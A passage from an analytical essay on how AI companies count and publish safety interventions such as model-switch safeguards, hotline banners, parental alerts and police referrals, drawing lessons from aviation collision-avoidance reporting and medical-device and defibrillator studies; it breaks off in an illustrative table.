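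This figure is more useful than a count alone because it has a denominator. But "less than 5%" is only an upper bound, so the actual rate could be 1% or 4.9%. A session with one switched answer presumably counts the same as a session with twenty, so the rate per request could be quite different.

Safeguards also activate much more often in some kinds of work than in others, which the average doesn't show. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests in which the safeguards interfered. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's accuracy fell from about 93% to 56%, which suggests that the safeguards intervened on a large share of the questions.

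Another test, Agents' Last Exam, allows a rough estimate of how often the safeguards divert tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that went to Opus 4.8, and the combined rate was 22.0%. If the combined rate is a simple average over all tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure because test tasks are not typical sessions, but it means a scientist might see the safeguards far more often than the published average implies.

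The system has also changed since June, so the launch figure may be out of date. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that flagged biology requests now go to a newer model, Opus 5.

A model switch can happen even when the user hasn't asked for anything dangerous. The classifiers for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 examine everything the model reads, including files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A student who asks for a summary of a web page could trigger the safeguard because of a paragraph she has never seen.

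### Reports under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish data on how they moderate content. The EU also prescribes templates for these reports, so companies have less choice over which numbers to show. OpenAI breaks down its moderation by type of violation, detection method and type of restriction, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. That is more detail than in any of its voluntary disclosures above.

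Readers still need to check the counting rules when a company reports in a template. OpenAI reports two actions when it hides a piece of content and closes the account behind it. It also counts warnings to users under "suspension of the service", so its suspension figures overstate how many people lost access. For the median response time in a broad category, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategory medians without weighting them by volume, so a subcategory with two cases counts as much as one with 2,000.

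Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of Claude's website and app. An outside search provider carried out some of the reported interventions by blocking web addresses at Anthropic's direction.

OpenAI's report for 2024 has a section on accuracy and the "possible rate of error", but it gives no error rate. OpenAI instead cites a 42% improvement in its moderation model's "area under precision recall curve". This measure summarises a detector's precision and recall across all possible thresholds. Its maximum is 1, so if the 42% is a relative improvement, the old model scored at most about 0.70. Readers cannot work out from the 42% figure how many harmless items the new model flags at the threshold OpenAI uses.

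Google publishes EU reports twice a year. The report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not Google's chatbot, Gemini.

### Police referrals and the Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI announced that it made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026. As Rijo points out, OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned threats against specific people, or how many led to arrests or charges. It also gave no figure for any earlier quarter.

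OpenAI is much more precise about contacts in the opposite direction, when governments ask it for data. For the first half of 2026, it lists 620 requests for information other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. The police start these requests, so they are not activations, but the figures show that OpenAI can break down its dealings with the authorities.

OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim that the referrals help disrupt violent plans. One is about a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of using ChatGPT to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his questions, without ChatGPT's replies.

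Rijo reports that the authorities released the farmer on August 13 after 54 days in custody, so his detention must have begun around June 20, before the third quarter started. If those dates are right, OpenAI's best-documented example is not one of the 200 referrals it is meant to illustrate. The other report, about a cyberstalking case in Florida, would show at most that one referral was useful.

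Much of the public interest in this number comes from the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI banned the attacker's account in June 2025 after repeated questions about gun violence. Brian Fishman, who leads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, later answered questions about the case at the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024. According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, he said that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning, its threshold for a referral, and that its process had improved since the shooting.

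A referral count for June 2025 would have left this case out, since OpenAI made no referral. It would be more useful to publish the number of accounts OpenAI banned for violent content alongside the number it referred to the police, so readers could see how many banned users it did not refer. They could not tell which of those users were dangerous, but a large gap would be a reason to ask how OpenAI decides which users to refer.

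### The planned Community Safety Report

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, beginning in early 2027 with an edition on July to December 2026. The report will cover violence prevention, other safety issues and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and include anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI has not said what that data will be. Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans, automatically ended chats, or error rates for the system that estimates users' ages.

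OpenAI is adding interventions that can follow one another, so a single total of "safety actions" could count the same person several times. CNA reports that OpenAI may pause an account after ChatGPT has ended several chats over a fixation on violence, and that it plans to notify the parents if the account belongs to a teenager. A teenager with four ended chats, one pause and one parental notice would add six to that total.

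OpenAI announced these safeguards on October 30 and said they would begin rolling out over the next few weeks. The first edition can therefore include at most about two months of ended chats, while the second could include six. Unless OpenAI states the start date or gives a monthly rate, the number will probably appear to rise sharply even if users' behaviour doesn't change.

The first edition would add only the last quarter of 2026 to the police referral figure already public. OpenAI would also have to publish totals for 2025 to show how far the number of referrals has risen since Tumbler Ridge.

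## How aviation counts and reports safety events

US aviation collects safety data through three channels. Airlines and other aircraft operators must notify the government of accidents and certain serious incidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff can report problems confidentially to NASA. Airlines and air traffic organisations also analyse recordings of ordinary flights, which lets them calculate how often an event happens per flight or per hour flown.

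| Channel | What starts a record | What the records can support | What they cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory notification | An accident or a listed incident | Investigations and totals of serious events | Estimates of how often safeguards activate |
| Voluntary reports to NASA | A person decides to report | Finding hazards and learning how they arose | Rates and trends |
| Routine monitoring | Automatic recording of flights | Rates per flight or flight hour | Explanations of why a crew acted as it did |

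An activation count for a chatbot comes from automatic logs, so it belongs in the third row.

### What operators must report

Part 830 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs mandatory reporting. Operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, of any accident or any event on a list of serious incidents. The current text, in eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, defines an accident as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. The listed incidents include in-flight fires, flight control failures and landings on the wrong runway. An operator must file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but needs to file one for a listed incident only if the NTSB asks.

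Many of the thresholds are easy to check, so two operators with the same facts should usually reach the same answer. For example, an injury is serious if it requires more than 48 hours in hospital, and damage to property other than the aircraft counts if it exceeds $25,000.

One item on the list concerns the activation of a safeguard. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, usually called TCAS, which picks up signals from nearby aircraft. When another aircraft comes close, TCAS first issues a *traffic advisory*, which alerts the pilots to it. If TCAS projects that the two aircraft will pass too close, it issues a *resolution advisory*, which tells the pilots to climb, descend, level off or avoid changing their vertical speed. A resolution advisory is the closest match in aviation to a crisis referral, because in both cases the product intervenes when a detector classifies a situation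 as dangerous, whether or not harm would have followed.

Operators have to report a resolution advisory only if the aircraft was on an instrument flight plan, which places it under air traffic control, and following the advisory was "necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision".

Until February 2016, operators also had to report every advisory in Class A airspace, which begins at 18,000 feet and admits only aircraft on instrument flight plans. The NTSB narrowed the rule after reviewing the notifications it had received, according to Avionics Today's *NTSB Issues Rule on ACAS Reporting* (2015). AIN's *Class A Airspace ACAS Reporting Revised* (2016) noted that nobody objected during the comment period.

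Radar data suggest that many of those notifications concerned routine flying. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) found that 71% of the Class A advisories in its data occurred when an aircraft levelled off about 1,000 feet above or below another, the standard vertical distance between aircraft on instrument flight plans. TCAS projects the aircraft's climb or descent onward without accounting for the pilots' plan to level off, so it warns them.

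The narrower rule keeps such cases away from investigators, but it makes the number of notifications harder to interpret. An operator now has to judge what would have happened if the pilots had ignored the advisory, and a cautious operator may report cases that another would leave out. The total could therefore change because operators have changed how they judge cases.

Like the old Class A rule, California's count of crisis referrals has no severity filter. The state asks for one total a year instead of a notification for each case, so the reports won't overwhelm its office. But the total will combine urgent cases with trivial ones, and readers won't be able to separate them.

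### Confidential reports to NASA

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts voluntary reports of hazards and mistakes. Its history begins with an October 1974 incident involving a United Airlines crew. The incident foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but United shared the information only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised limited protection from discipline. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, people in aviation still had misgivings about giving sensitive information to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976.

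NASA removes identifying details from each report, returns the slip with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original. The FAA can still find that the reporter broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The reporter must also have had no other violation in the previous five years, and must have filed within 10 days of the event or of learning about it.

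These protections encourage people to report, but they also influence what gets reported. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude can protect her licence by filing a report, while a pilot who notices a confusing chart gains nothing personally from filing one. The reports therefore probably overrepresent possible violations relative to other hazards.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. Annual reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656. The pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop is poor evidence that flying became safer.

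Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report* cites NASA's warning that it is difficult to infer how common a specific problem is from the data because people submit reports voluntarily, and that not everyone in aviation knows ASRS exists. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, criticizes the common practice of treating the data as statistically valid anyway.

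Analysts choose which reports to process fully and enter in the public database, and they combine several reports of the same event into one record. A search for "runway" therefore does not show how many reports were about runways or how many runway incidents occurred.

NASA also tried surveying pilots about safety-related incidents rather than waiting for them to volunteer reports. But a review found that the survey's data should not be used to measure rates or trends either (Wood, 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*).

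ASRS is much better at finding things to fix. In 2023, after an ASRS notice about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. One good report can be enough to prompt a fix like this, regardless of how many pilots had made the same mistake. Similarly, if a reviewer at an AI company noticed that parental alerts were going to an old email address, a single confidential report could get the fault repaired.

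### Advisories per flight hour

Routine monitoring captures events whether or not anyone decides to report them. In *flight-data monitoring*, airlines analyse the data their aircraft record on every flight. An aircraft's transponder can also send the details of a resolution advisory to a radar station, which leaves a record on the ground.

Drozdowski (2021), in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*, used these radar messages to calculate an advisory rate for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. The recordings covered 9.02 million flight hours in busy airspace over western and central Europe before the pandemic. After excluding 14 anomalous sequences, he counted 1,242 advisories in 1,072 encounters between aircraft, or one advisory per 7,259 flight hours and one encounter per 8,410.

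The two rates differ because both aircraft sometimes receive an advisory. Drozdowski also counted only the first advisory that each aircraft received in an encounter, although TCAS can change its instruction as the situation develops. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study of the same data, reports 1,256 first advisories and 1,503 advisories in total before exclusions. Counting every change of instruction would therefore have made the rate about 20% higher for the same flights.

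Airlines' own recordings showed a higher rate, with one advisory per 3,400 to 6,691 flight hours on short- and medium-haul fleets. The highest airline rate was about twice the radar rate. Both sources could be right, because they cover different flights and some fleets spend more time in situations that trigger advisories.

The choice of flights or hours as the denominator also affects how fleets compare. Long-haul aircraft had about one advisory per 1,050 flights, two to three times the rate of the short- and medium-haul fleets, which had one per 2,475 to 3,603 flights. But if the average long-haul flight lasts eight hours, the long-haul rate is one advisory per 8,400 hours, lower than for any of the other fleets. A chatbot company's choice of users, conversations or messages as its denominator can reverse a ranking in the same way.

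Drozdowski reports that the number of advisories dropped to 25–30% of its earlier level as traffic fell during the pandemic. Without the flight hours, a reader could mistake this drop for a great improvement in safety.

### Advisories that nobody needed

TCAS can issue an advisory when there is no risk of collision, so the rate of advisories is not the rate of near-collisions. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, calls such an advisory "unnecessary" if TCAS worked as specified. Olszta and Olson tried to find out how often advisories are unnecessary, using 36,689 advisories recorded around five US metropolitan areas in 2008 and 2009.

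The study found that about 66% of the TCAS advisories involved aircraft roughly 500 feet apart vertically. US procedures allow that distance between an aircraft on an instrument flight plan and one whose pilot is navigating by sight, but TCAS uses a vertical threshold of at least 600 feet, so two aircraft that are both obeying the rules can trigger an advisory. Another 7% involved aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart. Normal, safe procedures may therefore account for almost three quarters of the advisories.

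This does not establish that three quarters were false alarms, because software sorted the encounters by their geometry and nobody examined each one for danger. Some of the aircraft may have ended up 500 feet apart because a pilot followed the advisory.

Olszta and Olson also defend many of these warnings. When two aircraft are 500 feet apart, pilots have little time to react if one suddenly climbs or descends towards the other, and the designers of TCAS deliberately set it to alert them then. Most of the advisories called for little or no change to the flight path, and only about 15% of those linked to normal spacing called for a climb or descent.

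Anthropic makes a similar argument for showing its hotline banner to people who may not need it. The argument is convincing when a false alarm only means that the user sees an unnecessary banner, but it would be a weak defence of a system that wrongly referred people to the police.

Combining the two studies would not show that about a quarter of Europe's advisories were necessary, because the American study has no flight hours and the two sets of advisories are quite different. In US monitoring, 40–45% of advisories told pilots only not to change their vertical speed in a certain direction, compared with about 13% of first advisories in the European data. The share of unnecessary advisories probably differs as well.

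### What pilots did next

Radar keeps tracking the aircraft after an advisory, so researchers can check whether the pilots followed it and whether it helped. Michalski and Drozdowski examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, because a shorter one might not give pilots time to respond. They found that pilots often did not follow the advisories correctly, and that for some types only about a third of responses were correct.

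Correct responses increased the vertical distance between the aircraft, while incorrect ones reduced it. This is much better evidence than a count of advisories because it connects the warning to people's responses and the result. A company that shows a hotline number generally can't make that connection.

The alerts follow a common standard, but the results still depended on the method. One method compared the aircraft's vertical speed with fixed thresholds, while the other allowed for pilots' reaction time and gave credit to crews that were still turning a climb into a descent. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add indicators that use the second method to its shared dashboard in 2025. EASA's *COCAM*, a European project on monitoring these alerts, set out to identify what regulators and airlines would have to harmonise before they could compare and combine their data.

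### Where the analogy breaks down

Aviation has already dealt with several of the problems in AI safety reporting. It reports serious incidents and routine alerts through separate channels. Its monitoring studies give the number of alerts per flight hour, state how they treat repeated alerts and accept that many alerts are unnecessary. An AI company could copy all of these practices without waiting for a regulator.

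The main objection is that aviation's figures are easier to check. Radar stations record flights independently of the airline, so their data can reveal undercounting. FAA's *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances* (1995) also requires pilots to tell controllers when following an advisory makes them depart from an instruction, so controllers learn of some advisories directly. With a chatbot, the company usually holds the only full record of the conversations, the detector's flags and the interventions. Outsiders can run test conversations, but these don't show how often the detector activates in real use.

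Collision-avoidance systems on different aircraft also follow the same logic. Drozdowski could assume that every aircraft in his data used the same version of TCAS, since European rules require it. So if one airline has more advisories than another, the likely reasons are where and how it flies. A chatbot, by contrast, may show more hotline banners than another only because its detector is more sensitive, and the company can change that detector at any time.

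Researchers can measure the distance between two aircraft, but they have no equivalent measurement for suicidal intent. Somebody has to interpret what the user wrote, and qualified people can disagree, as clinicians did when they judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI. A larger sample of conversations would not remove that disagreement.

Privacy is also harder to protect in chat logs than in flight data. Olszta and Olson's laboratory removed each aircraft's address and the day of the month before storing its data, and the flight paths remained useful. A conversation about someone's divorce, illness and workplace may identify her even without her name. Outside researchers would probably need controlled access to chat logs instead of a public database.

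An AI version of ASRS faces a different obstacle. The FAA can promise not to fine a pilot because it controls the penalty. A state agency could waive its own fines for an AI company, but users could still sue under the new chatbot laws. Protecting individual employees who report faults seems more workable, and an independent body could receive their reports, as NASA does for pilots.

These objections don't justify publishing less. If anything, a company whose records nobody else can check should disclose more than an airline needs to about how it produced its figures. The closest substitute for radar would be an outside auditor who can recount the interventions in a random sample of the original logs and compare the result with the published total.

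## How medical device reporting treats counts

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, receives over two million reports a year about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve a device. The agency warns against using these reports to calculate how often a device causes harm. Researchers have much better figures for implantable defibrillators, because these devices record the heart's activity when they intervene and specialists can check afterwards whether the intervention was appropriate.

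### Who must report, and when

Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires reports from manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals and nursing homes. Doctors and patients can file reports voluntarily.

| Who reports | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury | 30 calendar days |
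| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 work days |

Under FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer must report an event within five work days of learning about it if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

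A manufacturer must file a report once it has information "from any source" that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It does not have to establish the cause first (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*).

A defibrillator that correctly shocks a patient out of a deadly rhythm has neither malfunctioned nor injured anyone, so Part 803 doesn't require a report of the shock. The reports therefore cover incidents, and nobody could use them to count how often defibrillators activate.

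### Why the reports cannot give rates

The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the agency says the data are not intended for evaluating rates, tracking changes in rates over time or comparing devices.

The number of reports about a medical device is an unreliable measure of how often it causes harm. Some injuries go unreported, since a nurse may not connect an injury with a device or may not report it. A report doesn't establish that the device caused the event, and often nobody has verified the circumstances or examined the device. The reports also don't include the number of devices in use, so a widely used pump could have more reports than a dangerous one that few hospitals buy.

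Duplicate reports can also inflate the count. According to FDA's *MDR Data Files*, if a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, the database will contain four records of it. Follow-up reports are easier to handle because they keep the original report's number.

The number of reports can also change even if the risk stays the same. The FDA warns that the count may change because doctors use a technology more, a company changes its reporting process, or the news media cover a problem. Like NASA's confidential reports from pilots, these records are more useful for finding hazards than for measuring them.

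Chatbot companies log hotline banners automatically, which avoids most of the under-reporting. But California's published totals, like MAUDE, will not show how much the products were used.

### The reports that the public could not see

From 1997 to 2019, the FDA also ran an *alternative summary reporting* programme. Manufacturers could request an exemption that let them report well-known problems in regular summaries instead of individually. Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, wrote in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the agency had granted 108 of these exemptions.

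The programme sensibly aimed to make repetitive reports quicker to review. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who helped create it, said that about 15 people were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many so similar that the work was "mind-numbing". With a spreadsheet, reviewers could quickly look for new problems or a sudden rise in old ones. His account appears in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, the March 2019 KFF Health News investigation that made the programme widely known.

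But the summaries did not appear in MAUDE, the public database. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports about them. MAUDE therefore held less than 1% of that year's reports. After a stapler locked up during an appendix operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

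The exemptions also made comparisons between manufacturers unfair. Medtronic used them for stapler-related reports until July 2017, while the other major manufacturer, Ethicon, said it had not. Until then, anyone comparing the two companies in MAUDE was setting a partial count against a fuller one. A consultant to device companies told KFF Health News that sales representatives could print out only the public reports and use them to win over doctors.

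In 2017, the FDA began to require a public "companion report" with the number of events in each quarterly summary. This was an improvement, but it created new ways to miscount. Counting the reports in MAUDE can miss events, because one companion report may summarise many of them, and adding those events to the original summaries counts them twice. The FDA warned about double counting when it released the old files.

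A separate exemption for lawsuits caused a similar problem. Manufacturers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports sagging organs, could file one "injury" report and attach a spreadsheet with as many as 1,175 alleged injuries. In February 2019, FDA officials told an advisory panel about 476 adverse events in 2017 involving one type of mesh. They did not mention nearly 12,000 reports that eight mesh makers had filed under the lawsuit exemption that year, according to KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*. The FDA replied that those reports lacked the detail to show whether they were relevant. That may be true, but the agency could have told the panel that the reports existed and why it had left them out.

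The FDA ended alternative summary reporting in June 2019 and published more than six million of its records. The last 13 manufacturers with exemptions made dental implants, pacemaker electrodes and implantable defibrillators. A newer programme still lets companies summarise certain malfunctions every quarter, but the summaries are public, and companies may not use them to report deaths or serious injuries.

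When a manufacturer's reporting exemption ends, the rise in reports can look like a safety crisis. Medtronic reported 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving surgical staples (not staplers) in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended. Most of that rise probably came from the change in reporting.

Summarising routine events is reasonable. The FDA's mistake was to keep the summaries out of public view while doctors treated MAUDE as the record. An AI company that publishes a total should state which interventions it leaves out and report the most serious cases individually. If it moves some hotline notices into a new category, it should recalculate the previous year's total, or readers may mistake the drop for an improvement.

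### Appropriate and inappropriate shocks

An *implantable cardioverter-defibrillator* (ICD) monitors a patient's heart and treats dangerous rhythms in the lower chambers. The main ones are ventricular tachycardia, in which those chambers beat too fast, and ventricular fibrillation, in which they quiver and stop pumping blood. The ICD can respond with antitachycardia pacing, a short burst of rapid pulses that may restore a normal rhythm, or with a shock.

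Researchers call a treatment *appropriate* if the patient had ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation when the device delivered it, and *inappropriate* if not. Common causes of inappropriate shocks, which are false positives, include a fast rhythm in the heart's upper chambers, electrical noise from a faulty lead, and "oversensing", in which the device mistakes another signal for a heartbeat.

An ICD cannot reliably classify its own treatments as appropriate or inappropriate, because if it could always detect false alarms, it would not deliver shocks for them. Specialists in heart rhythm therefore examine the stored *electrogram*, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In *Temporal evolution of clinical event risk after primary-prevention ICD implantation*, two specialists reviewed every treatment independently, and the study counted a treatment as appropriate only if both agreed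 that it was. In *Clinical significance of precedent asymptomatic non-sustained ventricular tachycardias on subsequent ICD interventions*, a third specialist helped settle disagreements. The first rule can give a lower count of appropriate treatments from the same recordings, so a study has to state which rule it used.

Reviewing every recording is impractical for a large group of patients. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Electrogram Adjudication for Device Registries* (2011) started with 81,081 patients whose devices sent data to a remote monitoring system and took a random sample of 2,000 patients with 5,279 shock episodes. A committee of seven specialists classified 70% of the episodes as appropriate, which corresponds to precision in the terms used for chatbots, and 30% as inappropriate. A chatbot company could use the same method on its hotline banners, although its reviewers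 would have less information to judge from.

A review of shocks alone cannot find cases in which the device detected a dangerous rhythm but failed to treat it. In *Performance and Safety of the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through Long-Term Follow-Up*, which covers a newer type of ICD, the committee also reviewed detected spontaneous episodes, whether or not the device had treated them, except very brief ones. This wider review would still miss a rhythm that the device never detected.

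Studies of ICDs often count the patients who received shocks instead of the shocks themselves. The American College of Cardiology's *How Many ICD Patients Receive Appropriate Shock Therapy By 10 Years?* (2025) reports that 4% of patients in one study received an inappropriate shock within one year of the implant, and 19% within ten years. Among patients who received the device as a precaution, before any life-threatening rhythm, 32% had an appropriate shock within ten years. The ICD may still have been useful to the others in that group, just as a user who never sees a hotline banner may still have been protected.

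A patient who dies before receiving an appropriate treatment is not counted in these figures, so a group with many early deaths might appear to have fewer dangerous rhythms. To avoid this bias, *Temporal evolution of clinical event risk after primary-prevention ICD implantation* used a combined outcome of first appropriate treatment or death, whichever came first.

### MADIT-RIT: fewer treatments and fewer deaths

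Doctors once thought an ICD should treat a fast rhythm quickly and at a fairly low heart rate. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that they accepted more inappropriate shocks as a tradeoff for preventing sudden death.

The MADIT-RIT trial, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2012, tested this idea. It randomly assigned 1,500 patients at 98 centres, all of whom had received the device as a precaution, to one of three ways of programming it. The table shows how long a fast rhythm had to last before treatment began with each.

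| Heart rate (beats per minute) | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The trial followed patients for an average of 1.4 years and compared the groups using hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 0.5 means that, at any given time, events occur at half the rate seen in the comparison group, here the patients with conventional programming.

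| Outcome | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| First inappropriate treatment | 0.21 (0.13–0.34) | 0.24 (0.15–0.40) |
| Death from any cause | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Both new settings reduced first inappropriate treatments by more than three quarters. The death rate in the high-rate group was less than half that in the conventional group. The estimated death rate was also lower in the delayed group, but the interval just includes 1, which would mean no difference.

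If more activations meant more safety, the conventional group should have done best. It had the most inappropriate treatments and the highest death rate.

The new settings also reduced appropriate treatments, without an increase in adverse outcomes. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) takes this as a sign that many of the slower ventricular tachycardias stop on their own. The conventional setting treated them before they could stop, and each treatment counted as appropriate because the tachycardia was real. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* calls such treatments "unnecessary". They resemble the collision warnings pilots receive when two aircraft are flying safely at standard distances.

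It is less clear why fewer patients died. The American College of Cardiology described the results as "hypothesis generating" and suggested that antitachycardia pacing, as well as shocks, might do harm. A later analysis, *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* (2014), found that both inappropriate treatment and appropriate shocks were associated with a higher risk of death. Worsening heart disease could cause both the shocks and the deaths, so these associations don't show that the shocks killed anyone. The same analysis found no higher risk in patients who had received only appropriate pacing, which is some evidence against the idea that pacing itself is dangerous.

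Another study, reported in MDedge's *ALTITUDE Study*, found that inappropriate shocks did not increase mortality. Boston Scientific, which makes ICDs, funded both that study and MADIT-RIT. MADIT-RIT is stronger evidence than either set of associations because it assigned programming to patients at random. It shows that the choice of setting mattered, but not which of the avoided treatments would have been harmful.

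Other research supports the finding that ICDs can safely intervene less often. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that in the ADVANCE III trial, devices that waited longer before treating gave fewer inappropriate shocks, and patients did not faint more often. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats per minute. Its investigators attributed no deaths to that programming, although the registry had no randomised comparison group.

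A company that reports twice as many activations as last year has not shown that its users are safer. The experience with defibrillators doesn't mean that chatbots should show fewer hotline banners, though, because an unnecessary banner usually does little harm, while an unnecessary shock is painful and can disturb the heart's rhythm.

The trial's design is also worth copying. Every patient had a working defibrillator, and the groups differed only in when it acted. An AI company could similarly compare two reasonable detector thresholds, which would be much easier to defend than withholding the hotline number from one group.

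### How many devices are in use

A hospital has to implant an ICD, so there is a record of each patient who receives one, unlike with a drugstore thermometer. Researchers can therefore count the patients who could have had a shock. *Inappropriate implantable cardioverter defibrillator shocks*, a Japanese study of events from 1997 to 2014, asked 50 institutions for their total number of ICD implants and a form for each patient with an inappropriate treatment. The total provides a denominator, which MAUDE lacks.

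A *device registry* collects such records routinely. An Edwards Lifesciences spokeswoman told KFF Health News that the FDA required the company to use a registry to track every patient who received its Sapien 3 heart valve. With a complete list of patients, researchers can calculate the share who were injured or died, as long as someone keeps following them. Manufacturers of ICDs also publish product performance reports, which typically list the number of each model implanted, the estimated number still in service, and the confirmed malfunctions.

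These reports measure hardware reliability. An ICD that shocks a patient because it misread a harmless rhythm may be working as designed, so devices with a low malfunction rate can still deliver many inappropriate shocks. A chatbot company that reported only how often its banner failed to load would likewise leave out false alarms.

Manufacturers also depend on others to tell them when a device leaves service. If nobody reports that a patient has died or had the device removed, the estimate of active devices will be too high and the malfunction rate too low. Chatbot companies have a similar problem with dormant accounts, because counting those accounts as users would make the activation rate look lower.

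Registries need to know which device each patient has. The FDA requires a unique code on device labels, and its public database contained more than two million device records in 2019. Chatbot detectors have no equivalent public code. A company could give each detector a version number and report its activations separately, so readers could tell when a change in the count coincided with a new detector.

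### Missing recordings and unknown outcomes

In ICD research, specialists can check a recording against an agreed definition, but reviewers of a chat log have no such definition. Even if they agree about a message, they could all be wrong about the person who wrote it. Their judgement is a useful measure of how the detector handles the text, but it doesn't establish what the user was going through.

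The difference in follow-up matters just as much. MADIT-RIT could link each patient's device programming to whether the patient survived. To learn what happened to a user after she saw a hotline banner, a chatbot company would need her consent to contact her later or link her account to health records. The users most willing to agree might differ from those in the greatest danger.

Even with consent, a chatbot trial would have trouble measuring an effect on deaths. Patients in MADIT-RIT had serious heart disease, so enough of them died in 1.4 years for a trial of 1,500 people to detect a difference. Deaths would be far rarer among users who see a hotline banner, because many of them are not at risk. A trial of the same size would probably be too small to detect even a large effect. A company could instead ask consenting users whether they contacted a crisis service and whether it helped.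 Their answers would be weaker evidence than survival data, but better evidence of the banner's value than a count of how often it appeared.

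## Deciding what counts as one activation

Heart researchers can count shocks or the patients who received them, and Drozdowski counted only the first collision advisory that each aircraft received in an encounter. Chatbot companies face a similar choice with more options, and the three state laws leave most of it to them. A company has to decide which stage of an intervention to count, which forms of intervention qualify, how to count repeats, and which users and products to include. Any of these decisions can change the total even if the chatbot and its users behave as before.

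### Which stage to count

The stages are easy to see in OpenAI's parental alerts because they involve staff as well as software. Parents of teenagers with linked accounts receive an alert about self-harm only after the human review described earlier. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes a similar process for conversations about violence, but parents are alerted to those only if OpenAI bans the account. A single total of parental alerts would therefore combine alerts about possible self-harm with alerts about possible violence toward others.

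Trusted-contact alerts for adults have an extra stage, the advance notice to the user. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, if the user doesn't receive this notice, nobody reviews the conversation and no alert goes out. The figures below are invented and cover one month of such cases.

| Counting point | Total | Why it differs from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that the detector flags | 1,000 | – |
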